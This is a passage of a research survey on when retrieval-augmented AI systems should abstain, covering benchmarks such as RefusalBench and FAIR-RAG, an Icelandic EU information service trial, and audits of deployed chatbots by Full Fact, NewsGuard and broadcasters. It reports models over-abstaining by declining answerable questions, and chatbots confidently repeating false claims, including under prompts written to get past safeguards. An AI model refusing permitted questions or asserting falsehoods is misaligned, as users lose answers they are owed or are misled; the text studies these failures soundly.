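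On three larger sets of questions, where a model labelled the documents as sufficient or insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered between 33% and 61% of the questions with insufficient documents. They had a fair chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and they remembered other answers from training. Sometimes the documents were sufficient and had been mislabelled. Joren and colleagues count correct answers from memory as successes, so they advise against always abstaining when documents are insufficient. A public service that promises grounded answers should be stricter, because an answer from memory is not grounded in its documents.

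### What irrelevant documents do

Models can also make the opposite error, over-abstention, by declining questions they could answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested models of about 7 billion parameters on short factual questions that a single document could answer. They first asked each question repeatedly without documents to establish which answers the model knew. They then asked again with ten documents, either all irrelevant or including one that helped. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning, so that they would be hard to dismiss.

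Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions within its knowledge and got 22% of them wrong. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined 36% of them and got 50% wrong, leaving about 14% right. The published rates imply that it declined 37% of the questions outside its knowledge, so whether it abstained was almost unrelated to whether a question was within its knowledge. When one of the ten documents was helpful, it declined no questions and answered 86% of all questions correctly.

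Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to abstain in several ways. One was R-Tuning, the method in which a model practises "I don't know" on questions it has failed. In others the model practised with documents in the prompt. One version saw only irrelevant documents and learned to say "I don't know" when it did not remember the answer. Another saw helpful and irrelevant documents together and always practised the correct answer. The first three columns of figures come from the test with ten irrelevant documents, and the last from the test with one helpful document among ten:

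| Version | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Calibration error | Accuracy with a helpful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36% | 37% | 0.325 | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 76% | 0.408 | 79% |
| Practice with irrelevant documents | 27% | 58% | 0.216 | 64% |
| Practice with both kinds | 0% | 0% | 0.189 | 82% |

The calibration error is a Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Of these four versions, only the one trained with irrelevant documents clearly separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Yet the best-calibrated version never abstained. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better abstention does not necessarily bring better calibration or higher accuracy.

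The last column, partly calculated from Zhou and colleagues' other figures, shows how far accuracy can fall. The version that was best at abstaining answered 64% of questions correctly when a helpful document was present, against 86% for the untrained model. It had learned to decline questions it could not answer from memory, and it sometimes declined even when the answer was in the prompt. The researchers' overall score for this version is higher, at 79%, because, as they caution, it credits abstentions on questions the model could not answer from memory, whether or not a document now answered them.

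Their standard also differs from that of a restricted service, because they treat it as a mistake to decline a question the model can answer from memory, even when all ten documents are irrelevant. One of their remedies compares the model's uncertainty with and without documents, and lets it rely on memory when that seems safe. The student-finance service should abstain when the documents are irrelevant, even if the model could answer from memory. For such a service, the 50% of known questions that the untrained model got wrong are far more worrying than the 36% it declined.

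### Planting defects in good documents

Irrelevant documents test only one way in which evidence can fall short. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started from questions that leading models had answered correctly from supplied text, and then damaged either the question or the text. A language model made each change by following one of 176 instructions, which fall into six kinds. Applied to the student's case, they might look like this:

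| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The documents use "study time" for both the standard and the maximum period |
| Contradiction | One page grants two semesters and another grants four |
| Missing information | No document gives the length of the extension |
| False premise | She asks why the office abolished an extension that still exists |
| Wrong level of detail | She asks for the average grant, and the documents give two students' payments |
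| Opinion or prediction | She asks whether extending her studies is a good idea |

Each kind of change comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader can still answer the question, so abstaining counts as over-abstention. At the other two, the model should abstain. Four models produced the changes, and a case entered the test only if all four approved it. This strictness was justified because, on single-passage cases, models approved 91% of their own changes but 82% of the others'. An expert checked 180 finished cases from each version of the test and accepted 93% of the single-passage cases and 88% of the ten-passage cases.

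The models under test had to give either an answer or a code for their reason to abstain. With a single passage, the best of the leading models, Claude 4 Sonnet, abstained for the right reason in 73% of the cases that called for it. With ten passages it managed 36%, and no model reached half:

| Model | Abstained for the right reason, ten passages |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 46% |
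| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36% |
| Nova Pro | 36% |
| Nova Premier | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% |
| o4-mini | 26% |

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The scores also overstate the danger to users, because they count an abstention for the wrong reason as a failure. With a single passage, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the questions it should have declined, but it named the right reason in just 54% of its abstentions. It also declined 63% of the answerable questions. o4-mini declined fewer of the answerable questions (18%) but answered more of those it should have declined (21.5%). With ten passages, Nova Premier answered 54% of the questions it should have declined, which is a real danger to users.

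The reason a model gives for abstaining matters to an operator, because a student can reword an ambiguous question, but someone must correct a page if the sources contradict each other. Models recognised missing information most easily, in 76% to 98% of the single-passage cases. No model recognised the wrong level of detail more than 31% of the time, and the usual mistake was to report missing information instead. That mistake would do little harm, since a student who asked for an average would learn either way that the documents can't give her one. The categories overlap enough that Muhamed and colleagues had to rank them for cases that fit more than one.

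Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason longer before replying improved its score by less than one point.

### Checking the evidence before writing

An operator can use a separate check, rather than the model that writes the answer, to decide whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with people on 93% of Joren and colleagues' 115 questions. It wrongly judged the documents sufficient for four questions and insufficient for four others. In many of their tests, combining a smaller model's sufficiency label with the answering model's own confidence raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points, though in one test it added nothing.

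Training the model that writes the answers was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples that paired insufficient documents with "I don't know". Its abstentions on MuSiQue questions then fell from 12% to 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. Reward training might work better, but they did not try it.

A check can also direct further searching. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, illustrate this with a request to compare the architecture of the building that houses the Mona Lisa with that of the London museum that houses the Rosetta Stone. Their system proceeds as follows:

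1. A model splits the request into separate searches, one for each building.
2. The retriever fetches documents, and a model discards the irrelevant ones. The rest identify the Louvre and the British Museum.
3. The check turns the request into a list of required findings, here the name and style of each building, and marks those that the documents support. Both styles are missing, so the evidence is insufficient.
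4. A model writes new searches for the gaps alone, such as "architectural style of the Louvre Museum". The system adds the results to its evidence and repeats the check.
5. When the check has confirmed every finding, or after three rounds, a model writes the answer. Its instructions are to use only the evidence, cite every claim, and say so if the evidence is insufficient.

When Llama 3 8B was used for every step, raising the limit from one round to three increased accuracy, as scored by a judge model, from 63% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 47% on MuSiQue. Simple RAG with one search reached 60% and 38%.

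The check is often wrong. A judge model rated its verdicts correct 83% of the time on MuSiQue and 72% on HotpotQA, but only 54% on TriviaQA, which is little better than chance. If the check wrongly labels the evidence sufficient, the search stops too early, and the student who asked about study time and tax benefits might get the study rule from the documents but only a guess about her taxes.

A wrong verdict of "insufficient" wastes time and money, since three rounds can use twice as much text as one. It can also make the answer worse. On TriviaQA, where one document usually suffices, the judge ranked answers lower with each extra round, probably because the additional documents distracted the writer.

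Aghajani Asl and colleagues traced 200 of the system's failures to their causes. The sufficiency check caused 24.5% of them, and failed retrieval caused 32.5%, mostly because the collection did not contain the information. In another 31%, the component that writes the answer had the right evidence but still got the answer wrong, which no sufficiency check can prevent.

A system ought to abstain when its collection lacks the information, but FAIR-RAG does not enforce this. After the third round, it passes the evidence to the writer even if the last verdict was "insufficient", and relies on the writer to follow its instructions. The tests gave no credit for abstaining, so the gains in accuracy are evidence of better searching but do not show whether the system abstains when it should. An operator who wants to enforce abstention would have to program the system to abstain after a final "insufficient"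 verdict, and then measure how many good answers this rule blocks.

### Artificial gaps and partial answers

The defects of a real corpus are usually harder to describe than a planted contradiction. A benefits page may imply a rule without stating it, or two offices may use the same word for different things. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that single, deliberate changes may not capture such defects. They also gave the models the documents directly, so their test doesn't cover what happens when a search returns the wrong ones. An operator also can't assume that their rates would hold in a live service. In the single-passage version, about two-thirds of the cases call for abstention, and even the answerable ones contain a planted flaw, so a model might decline far fewer ordinary questions.

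In most of these tests, a question also counts as either answerable or not. The student's original question has two parts, and the corpus may cover study time but not tax. The most useful reply would give the study rule, say that the documents don't answer the tax question, and refer her to the tax office. Joren and colleagues would class the documents as insufficient under their definition, although they suggest that a later check could give a graded score. RefusalBench requires models to give either a complete answer or a code, with no other text, so this reply would break its rules. Zhou and colleagues used questions with one short answer, so the problem hardly arises in their test.

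FAIR-RAG's checklist comes closest to what a partial answer needs, because it records both confirmed findings and gaps. The system uses this record to plan its next search, but an operator could also show it to the user. To test such replies, graders would have to mark each part as right, wrong or acknowledged as missing, and judge whether the gap is prominent enough. Otherwise, a student who reads that she gets two more semesters because of illness may stop there and assume that her tax benefits are safe.

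## A field comparison of vetted sources and open web search in Iceland

In 2026 the University of Iceland was preparing an AI system for Evrópuvefur (the Icelandic Web on European Affairs) to answer citizens' questions about the European Union. The information service opened in 2011, while Iceland was applying to join the EU, and fell largely dormant after the government suspended the talks in 2013. Iceland called a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume the talks, and 52.8% of voters said no (Bonini, 2026, *Iceland says no to the EU*). The Ministry for Foreign Affairs funds the service but has no editorial control over it, and its usefulness depends on whether people on both sides of the EU question trust it.

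*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-launch comparison of two versions of the system, one that answered from the service's own archive and one that answered from the open web.

### The two versions and the review

The archive holds 742 editor-approved answers, written by 87 contributors between 2011 and 2013. The curated corpus consisted of the roughly 670 answers about the EU, which nobody has updated since. For each question, the archive version retrieved the archived answers closest in meaning and passed them to one of Google's Gemini models. The model was prompted to base its response on these answers and to say so if they did not contain enough information.

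The web version also used Gemini, but the model ran its own searches and chose its own pages. Its prompt listed nearly a hundred trusted domains, mostly those of governments, EU institutions, statistical offices and international organisations, with instructions to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets. The search tool did not enforce the list.

Because the service had no users yet, the researchers generated the questions. They took passages from Esbvaktin, a fact-checking site about the referendum, grouped them by theme and had Gemini 3 Pro write questions from them. A second model checked that each question made sense on its own. The 287 questions that remained were mostly about policy reasoning and positions in the debate, but also covered history, common misconceptions, comparisons with other countries and the referendum itself. Both versions answered all of them.

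From early May to the start of July 2026, five social science students reviewed the answers. The university had chosen them for their knowledge of European affairs, and they ranged from bachelor's to doctoral level. They earned ISK 1,500 (about EUR 10.45) per reviewed answer, or roughly EUR 5,800 for their 551 evaluations. These covered 449 different answers, 262 from the archive version and 187 from the web version. The two versions' totals differ because the reviewers worked through a shared queue.

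A reviewer judged each answer yes or no on seven points: whether it answered the question, was accurate, drew on relevant sources, contained no hallucinations, kept to a suitable scope, read well in Icelandic, and was publishable with minor edits. The reviewer could also flag any cited source. Judging answers and sources separately let reviewers find good answers that relied on bad sources.

### How much the archive could answer

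The web version addressed the question far more often. Much of its lead on other points disappeared when Einarsson and colleagues counted only the evaluations in which the reviewer said that the question had been answered:

| Share of evaluations passing | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, question answered | Web, question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | | |
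| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy in the last two columns is not statistically significant, but the differences in language and publishability are. The archive version's better Icelandic may be partly due to its prompt and articles, which were in Icelandic, while the web version's prompt was in English.

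Reviewers saw both versions' answers to 179 of the questions. The web version answered 82 of these that the archive version did not, while the reverse was true for 8. Harder questions for one version therefore do not explain the gap in the first row.

In 87% of the evaluations where the archive version failed to answer, its response included a notice that Evrópuvefur's material was insufficient. Many models in RefusalBench failed to abstain in this way. The web version included such a notice in only about 1% of its answers, partly because the web nearly always has something on the subject. But only the archive version's prompt told the model to say when its sources were inadequate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the instruction.

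The archive version failed without a notice in roughly 7% of its evaluations, and the web version failed to answer in 8.5%. Two of the web failures were technical. The model returned its own search notes in one and raw output from the search tool in the other. In several others, the model answered a slightly different question from the one asked, often because the original question contained a false premise. For example, one question assumed that Iceland had adopted its 2011 draft constitution.

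The notice appeared in 70% of all archive answers, more than the share that failed to answer. These figures imply that about half of the answers reviewers accepted also had the notice. Many of these were probably partial answers, which the yes-or-no criterion doesn't allow for. This may be one reason reviewers disagreed about the criterion. On the 82 answers that had more than one reviewer, reviewers agreed only 66% of the time on whether the answer addressed the question. Chance disagreement could not produce a split of 82 to 8, but the archive version's 48.5% might have been noticeably higher or lower if the reviewers had shared a rule for partial answers.

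The review also penalized abstentions more than once. Judging by the published percentages, reviewers rated only a little over half of the archive version's abstentions as accurate, although a reply that only reports missing material contains little that could be wrong. Counting only answered questions avoids this problem, but the two versions answered different sets of questions. The archive version answered questions already written about by 2013, which may have been easier to get right than the ongoing disputes that only the web version attempted. Einarsson and colleagues therefore call this analysis exploratory. Comparing accuracy on the questions that both versions answered would be fairer.

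The scoring rule from earlier gives a rough idea of when each version is preferable. If unanswered questions count as abstentions, the archive version would give about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers per 100 questions, and the web version about 78 and 14. The web version scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about four times the reward for a right one. At the student-finance chatbot's penalty of 9, the archive version would score about −0.05 points per question and the web version −0.46. The threshold is very approximate, since it depends on a four-point difference in accuracy that may be due to chance.

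The archive's age seems to explain only part of its poor coverage. Einarsson and colleagues point out that it stops in 2013 while the debate has moved on, which fits the archive version leaving 59% of questions about positions in the debate unanswered. But it also left 55% of questions about historical context unanswered. It did best on questions about the referendum itself, leaving 31% unanswered, although there were only twelve of these. Some of the history may be recent, but the archive is also small, with 670 articles, and updating them would not cover topics that no article addresses.

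The questions may also have favoured the web version because they came from passages on Esbvaktin, the site it cited most (84 times). For some questions, the model may have found the page that inspired them. Real citizens ask about things that no website has discussed, so the web version's coverage would probably be lower in actual use.

### The sources behind the web answers

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187). They called 87 of the 110 flagged web sources untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant.

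Reviewers flagged 35% of the web search answers but only about 10% of the 1,088 individual citations. The rates differ because the reviewed answers cited almost six sources each on average, and one weak source was enough to flag an answer. Although most links lead to pages that reviewers did not flag, a reader who relies on a whole answer has about a one-in-three chance of relying partly on a flagged page.

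Reviewers explained 77 of the web flags in writing. The most common objections were that the source was partisan (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer should have cited the original source rather than a report of it (15). Others concerned blogs, Wikipedia, pages without references and broken links. Few comments said the page was false. One reviewer flagged an unfamiliar news site while noting that its information seemed correct, and another flagged a link that only needed its final slash removed. Several comments asked for peer-reviewed articles, a standard that suits university students but that most good journalism would not meet. The flags therefore measure how often the sources fell short of an academic reader's expectations more than how often they misled anyone.

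Whether a source is suitable can also depend on what the answer uses it for. One reviewer flagged an article when an answer cited it for facts, but considered the same article appropriate in a passage about what people were saying. Reviewers flagged Vísir, a mainstream news site, eight times, but every complaint about trustworthiness concerned opinion pieces by members of the public. A list of approved domains can't separate reporting from opinion pieces on the same site.

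Reviewers flagged a source in only 6% of the archive version's reviewed answers (16 of 262), but this figure can't be compared with the web version's 35%. Because editors had already vetted the archive, reviewers could flag its articles only as outdated, not as irrelevant. The model must have cited some irrelevant articles, because 22% of the archive answers that addressed the question failed the separate criterion on relevant sources. Reviewers applied this criterion to both versions, and 35% of the web answers that addressed the question failed it. The archive was therefore better by 13 points, a smaller gap than the flags suggest.

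The flags are also individual opinions. Only 40 of the 128 flags across both versions were on answers that more than one person had reviewed, and two reviewers each flagged a source in only six answers. The reviewers could see which version they were judging because the archive answers linked to local articles. As students of European affairs, they might also lean towards the EU. They most often flagged Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, but they also objected to an article from the pro-membership European Movement as not neutral. A national survey by Iceland's Media Commission gives some independent support for the flags on Útvarp Saga, because only 15% of respondents with an opinion considered it politically independent, the lowest figure for any outlet in the comparison.

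An operator might hope that an ordinary check of the answers would reveal weak sources. Einarsson and colleagues compared web answers with and without a flagged source to find out:

| Share of web answers passing | With a flagged source | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 93% |
| Suitable scope | 90% | 95% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| No hallucinations | 84% | 92% |
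| Relevant sources | 33% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 47% | 81% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that fluency and topical fit give no sign of whether the sources are sound. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because flagged answers did worse in every row and a comparison of this size could easily miss a real difference of eight or ten points. But the criteria in the first four rows would help little in finding bad sources, because most answers with a flagged source met each of them. An operator who looked only at these criteria would have approved those answers.

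The reviewers judged publishability in the same sitting in which they flagged the sources, and someone who has just marked a source as untrustworthy has an obvious reason not to publish the answer. The low publishability score therefore doesn't show that an experienced editor can sense a problem, and an editor who doesn't open the links might notice nothing.

### Asking the model to prefer trusted sites

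The web version cited these sources despite an instruction in its prompt to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. In a separate test in April 2026, Einarsson and colleagues measured the effect of this instruction by putting all 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro twice more, once with the part of the prompt about choosing sources and once without it. The model completed 549 of the 574 requests.

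With the instructions, 21% of 1,183 citations went to domains on the list, compared with 12% of 1,330 without them. The instructions added about one listed citation for every three answers and removed nearly one unlisted citation per answer, but most citations still went to unlisted domains.

The four in five citations that were off the list didn't necessarily break the instructions, because the prompt allowed other reputable sources where the listed ones lacked the material, as they would have on many questions. All eleven news outlets on the list publish in English, for example, so they offered little reporting in Icelandic on a domestic debate. The list also left out RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, so the 50 citations it received in each run all counted as off the list. Nobody reviewed the sources in this test, so it measures how closely the model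 kept to the list, not whether the sources got better.

The result is still discouraging for an operator who needs to know where answers come from. Four-fifths of the citations were to sources off the list, so the instruction cannot serve as a restriction. Enforcing the same list in the search tool would restrict the sources, but it would have removed those citations, including the ones to RÚV, and with them some of the coverage that was the web version's main advantage. The list would have to be much better before anyone enforced it, and it is unclear who should decide what belongs on it.

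The test also revealed a difference in cited sources that the researchers had not set out to study. The web answers written for the reviewers never cited RÚV, whereas the prompt test cited it regularly. Útvarp Saga appeared in 30 of the 287 answers written for review, but received only 10 citations in each run of the test. The Icelandic outlets cited in the answers written for review also had more right-leaning audiences on average. Einarsson and colleagues scored each outlet by the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, then averaged the scores over the citations. The average was +0.17 for the answers written for review and −0.01 for the test, compared with zero for the population as a whole.

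The two set-ups used the same model, questions and search tool, and nearly the same prompt. But the runs took place a few days apart, and the test required the model to return its citations in a fixed structure, whereas the system normally reads them from a list at the end of the answer. The researchers can't say which change mattered. Some of the shift may come from how the two set-ups recorded citations, since the test also traced redirected links to their final pages. Chance variation between runs seems less likely, because RÚV received exactly 50 citations in both runs of the test.

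An audit of sources therefore applies to one configuration of a system. Changing the format of the references looks cosmetic, so few operators would think to repeat a source review after doing it. The 35% figure has the same limitation, since it describes the web version as of spring 2026.

### Using the archive first

The two versions can be combined. In several web answers, reviewers noticed that the service's own archive had a better article than the page the model had cited. The researchers had left the archive off the list of trusted domains so that they could judge the rest of the web, but they recommend adding it in production. They also suggest expanding and maintaining the archive rather than letting the archive version rely less strictly on its articles.

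An operator could search the web only when the archive version abstains, much as the tiered system of Haque and colleagues did with its trusted sites. In the Iceland test, the archive version failed on 51.5% of questions, and 35% of the web version's answers had flagged sources. If that 35% rate held for the questions the archive missed, roughly 18 in every 100 questions would get an answer with a flagged web source. That is about half the rate of web search alone, with nearly the same coverage. But the web sources may well be worse on those questions, because the archive is weakest on the positions in a heated debate, and many web pages about such debates are partisan.

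A program would also need a reliable signal that the archive had failed. The notice of insufficient material would be an unreliable signal because it appeared in 70% of the archive version's answers, including many that reviewers accepted. If every notice triggered a web search, about 25 in every 100 questions would lead to a flagged web source, and the system would replace or dilute many answers that were good enough. It would be better to keep the archive's partial answer and label whatever the web adds.

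Einarsson and colleagues do not report which version the service adopted. They say that the system answered another batch of questions as the service "moved toward production". They also report that the reviewers edited 103 answers and marked them as ready to publish, leaving the decision to the editors.

Voters also had a source that was not written by a language model. In July, the National Electoral Commission announced a website with impartial information (*Information website on the matter of referendum*, 2026). The University of Iceland's Law Institute took on the work, and review groups went through the text before publication, according to the news site Vísir (*Mikið hitaefni en þessi texti á að vera hlutlaus*, "A hot topic, but this text should be neutral"). The website also had gaps. For instance, it did not cover whether Iceland would have to start adapting to EU rules as soon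 as talks began, one of the loudest disputes of the campaign. The commission's chair, Kristín Edwald, told Vísir that the site was not meant to settle contested points.

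## Outside audits of deployed chatbots

Outside auditors of ChatGPT and Gemini put questions to the product that the public uses and grade the replies. They can't rerun it with part of its prompt removed, as the Icelandic researchers could with their system.

A deployed chatbot's reply depends on that day's versions of the model, the search tool, the company's standing instructions and any filters. Tests of a model alone, such as AA-Omniscience, leave out most of these, so an audit comes closer to what a member of the public would have read. In an outside audit, developers also don't choose the evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* cites a study that found OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tested many variants of their models on a popular chatbot ranking and released only the best scores.

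Auditors usually cannot explain the errors they find. They don't know which passages the search returned or what standing instructions the chatbot had, and a company can replace the model overnight under the same product name. If a chatbot quotes last year's benefit rate, an auditor without a log of the retrieved passages can't tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

### The same questions every day

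In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a year-long series. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test"), a Turkish news report, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the questions began in mid-July.

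Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality covers whether claims are accurate, and transparency covers whether the chatbot gives its sources and admits uncertainty. An answer is timely if it is current, and consistent if it stays materially the same from day to day and when someone rewords the question. The last criterion, civic responsibility, covers whether answers are balanced on democratically important questions and avoid amplifying misinformation.

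Many answers were reliable, but some changed from day to day without good reason. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly named the women's European Championship of 2025 on some days and gave 2022 on others. An auditor who asked each model only once could have received the correct answer and missed the fault. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault. The chance of missing it in 70 daily tests is below one in a thousand, provided that each day's answer is independent of the others.

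A chatbot's answers should stay consistent only while the facts stay the same. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A chatbot that repeated the old rate every day would do well on consistency but badly on timeliness, so Full Fact needs both criteria.

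In one case the fact-checkers could work out how an error arose. On 4 August Gemini reported that 12,210 people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, while most of the models gave the right figure. Gemini's number is the total up to 1 August (14,526) minus the arrivals in July (2,316), so it had apparently done its own subtraction without removing the people who arrived on 1 August. The exact match makes this explanation convincing, but errors such as an outdated rate or a wrong year don't leave this kind of evidence.

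Several models also presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four. The answer to "Do I need ID to vote?", one of the 22 questions, depends on the nation because Scotland and Wales set the rules for their own elections. Similarly, when the consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots 15 questions about money, the answers tended to describe the United States unless the question mentioned the UK. In both cases, a chatbot could ask where the user lives instead of guessing or abstaining.

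Full Fact also reports that no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of its more sensitive civic questions. This is encouraging but probably doesn't extend to newer rumours. In an earlier trial, mentioned in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. That trial covered fake content and false claims that were circulating online (Full Fact, 2026). Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published an article on the claim, so publishing a correction was not enough. Long-running disputes about asylum or voting are an easier test because they have had years of corrections.

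The examples show that these errors happen, but not how often a typical user would encounter them. If all five chatbots answered all 22 questions on each of the 70 days, the fact-checkers would have had about 7,700 answers. That is plenty for judging how consistently each chatbot answers a given question, but the answers still cover only 22 questions. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said more generally that chatbots use the same confident tone whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet. Users therefore don't get the warning that an abstention, or even a hedge, would give them.

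### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, which audited chatbots for claims from the Kremlin-linked Pravda network, also regularly tests them on false claims in the news. These tests provide the longest record of how often chatbots decline to answer. For each round, analysts pick ten false claims spreading online and write three prompts for each: one neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one malicious request written to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Testing ten chatbots thus produces 300 replies.

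In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts sort the replies into three groups. A reply can refute the claim, repeat it, or do neither, which NewsGuard calls a non-response. A chatbot that says it lacks the context to judge, for example, has given a non-response. A reply that repeats the claim counts as false even if it also urges caution.

The figures for August 2024 and August 2025 come from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's text, and those for December 2024 from NewsGuard's *Monthly AI Monitor* (2025). Subtraction gives the share of refutations in the two August editions, and the last column leaves non-responses out:

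| Edition | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Refuted the claim | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard's headline finding in 2025 was that chatbots' false answers had almost doubled in a year. Refutations had also become more common, and NewsGuard's fail rate, which counts both false answers and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Which year was better depends on the error penalty, L. If non-responses count as abstentions, the two years score the same at L ≈ 0.8. At higher penalties, the 2024 chatbots score better because they gave more non-responses and fewer false answers. Because the fail rate treats "I don't know" as no better than a falsehood, it creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised in ordinary benchmarks.

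However, some non-responses may be safety refusals, such as when a chatbot turns down a malicious request to write propaganda. Part of the fall from 31% to zero could therefore reflect looser safeguards rather than greater confidence. Separate figures for the three kinds of prompt would help settle this.

Between the August editions, companies changed their chatbots to respond to more prompts instead of declining and gave them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). These changes made some answers more useful and accurate but spread misinformation in others. The Decoder reports that the chatbots began to draw on unreliable pages, including propaganda sites with names that resembled those of real newspapers. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.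 As an outside auditor, NewsGuard could see both changes but could not turn one off to measure the effect of the other.

The share of false answers varies too much from month to month for two editions to show a trend. It was 27% in November 2024 and 40% a month later. Every chatbot faces the same ten claims, so one unusually deceptive claim can affect 30 of the 300 replies and move the overall rate by up to ten points. Non-responses disappeared so completely that the choice of claims is less likely to explain that change.

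NewsGuard (2025) reported that 11 chatbots tested in June 2025 gave false answers or non-responses 40% of the time. Its monitor has since become quarterly. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put false answers at just over 28% in January 2026, a drop from August 2025 that is within the monitor's usual variation. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in May 2026 for the latest edition, which it supplies to people who fill in a form, whereas Full Fact publishes its questions, model answers and analysis openly.

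### Public services and the news

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 open and closed models on the kind of question that a government chatbot would receive. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) generated more than 22,000 questions with matching answers from the pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. One example is "How do I apply for Universal Credit?", about the country's main welfare benefit. They used a judge model to grade the replies, and measured factual accuracy, how often the models abstained and how long their replies were.

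Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely answered "I don't know" and tried to answer nearly everything. The Open Data Institute found that small and open models could compete with large commercial ones, and advised public bodies not to tie themselves to one supplier. It was more worried about how widely the quality of answers varied. A model with a good average score can still occasionally fail badly, and citizens who get a bad answer have no way of knowing it.

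Because the questions came from gov.uk, each has an answer there. The test can therefore show whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer, but not whether a system that searches gov.uk would abstain when the site doesn't contain the answer. The results appeared just after the government announced partnerships with Anthropic and Meta to develop assistants for public services. They raise concerns about the general-purpose models such assistants might use, but they don't measure how the assistants themselves perform.

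For the largest audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*).

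Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. The overall rate for the four assistants was 45%, so if each supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe any of the four very well, and it predates the release of Gemini 3.

This study treats abstention differently from NewsGuard's. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists both refusing to answer a legitimate news question and an over-confident tone as faults. To avoid both, an assistant has to answer when it has good grounds and admit when it doesn't. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because the assistants compete with them for audiences, but they are also well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their stories.

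### Provocative questions and old models

In an audit published in BMJ Open and covered by newspapers in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated every reply. They found 49.6% of the replies problematic, 30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly", according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). The chatbots refused outright only twice in 250 replies, according to *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*.

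Tiller and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes how they wrote prompts to push the models towards it. One question asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer, which presupposes that some are. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, and desperate patients do ask them. Half of the answers were problematic, but that doesn't mean half of all health answers are, because people also ask plain questions, such as how long to keep a sprained ankle raised.

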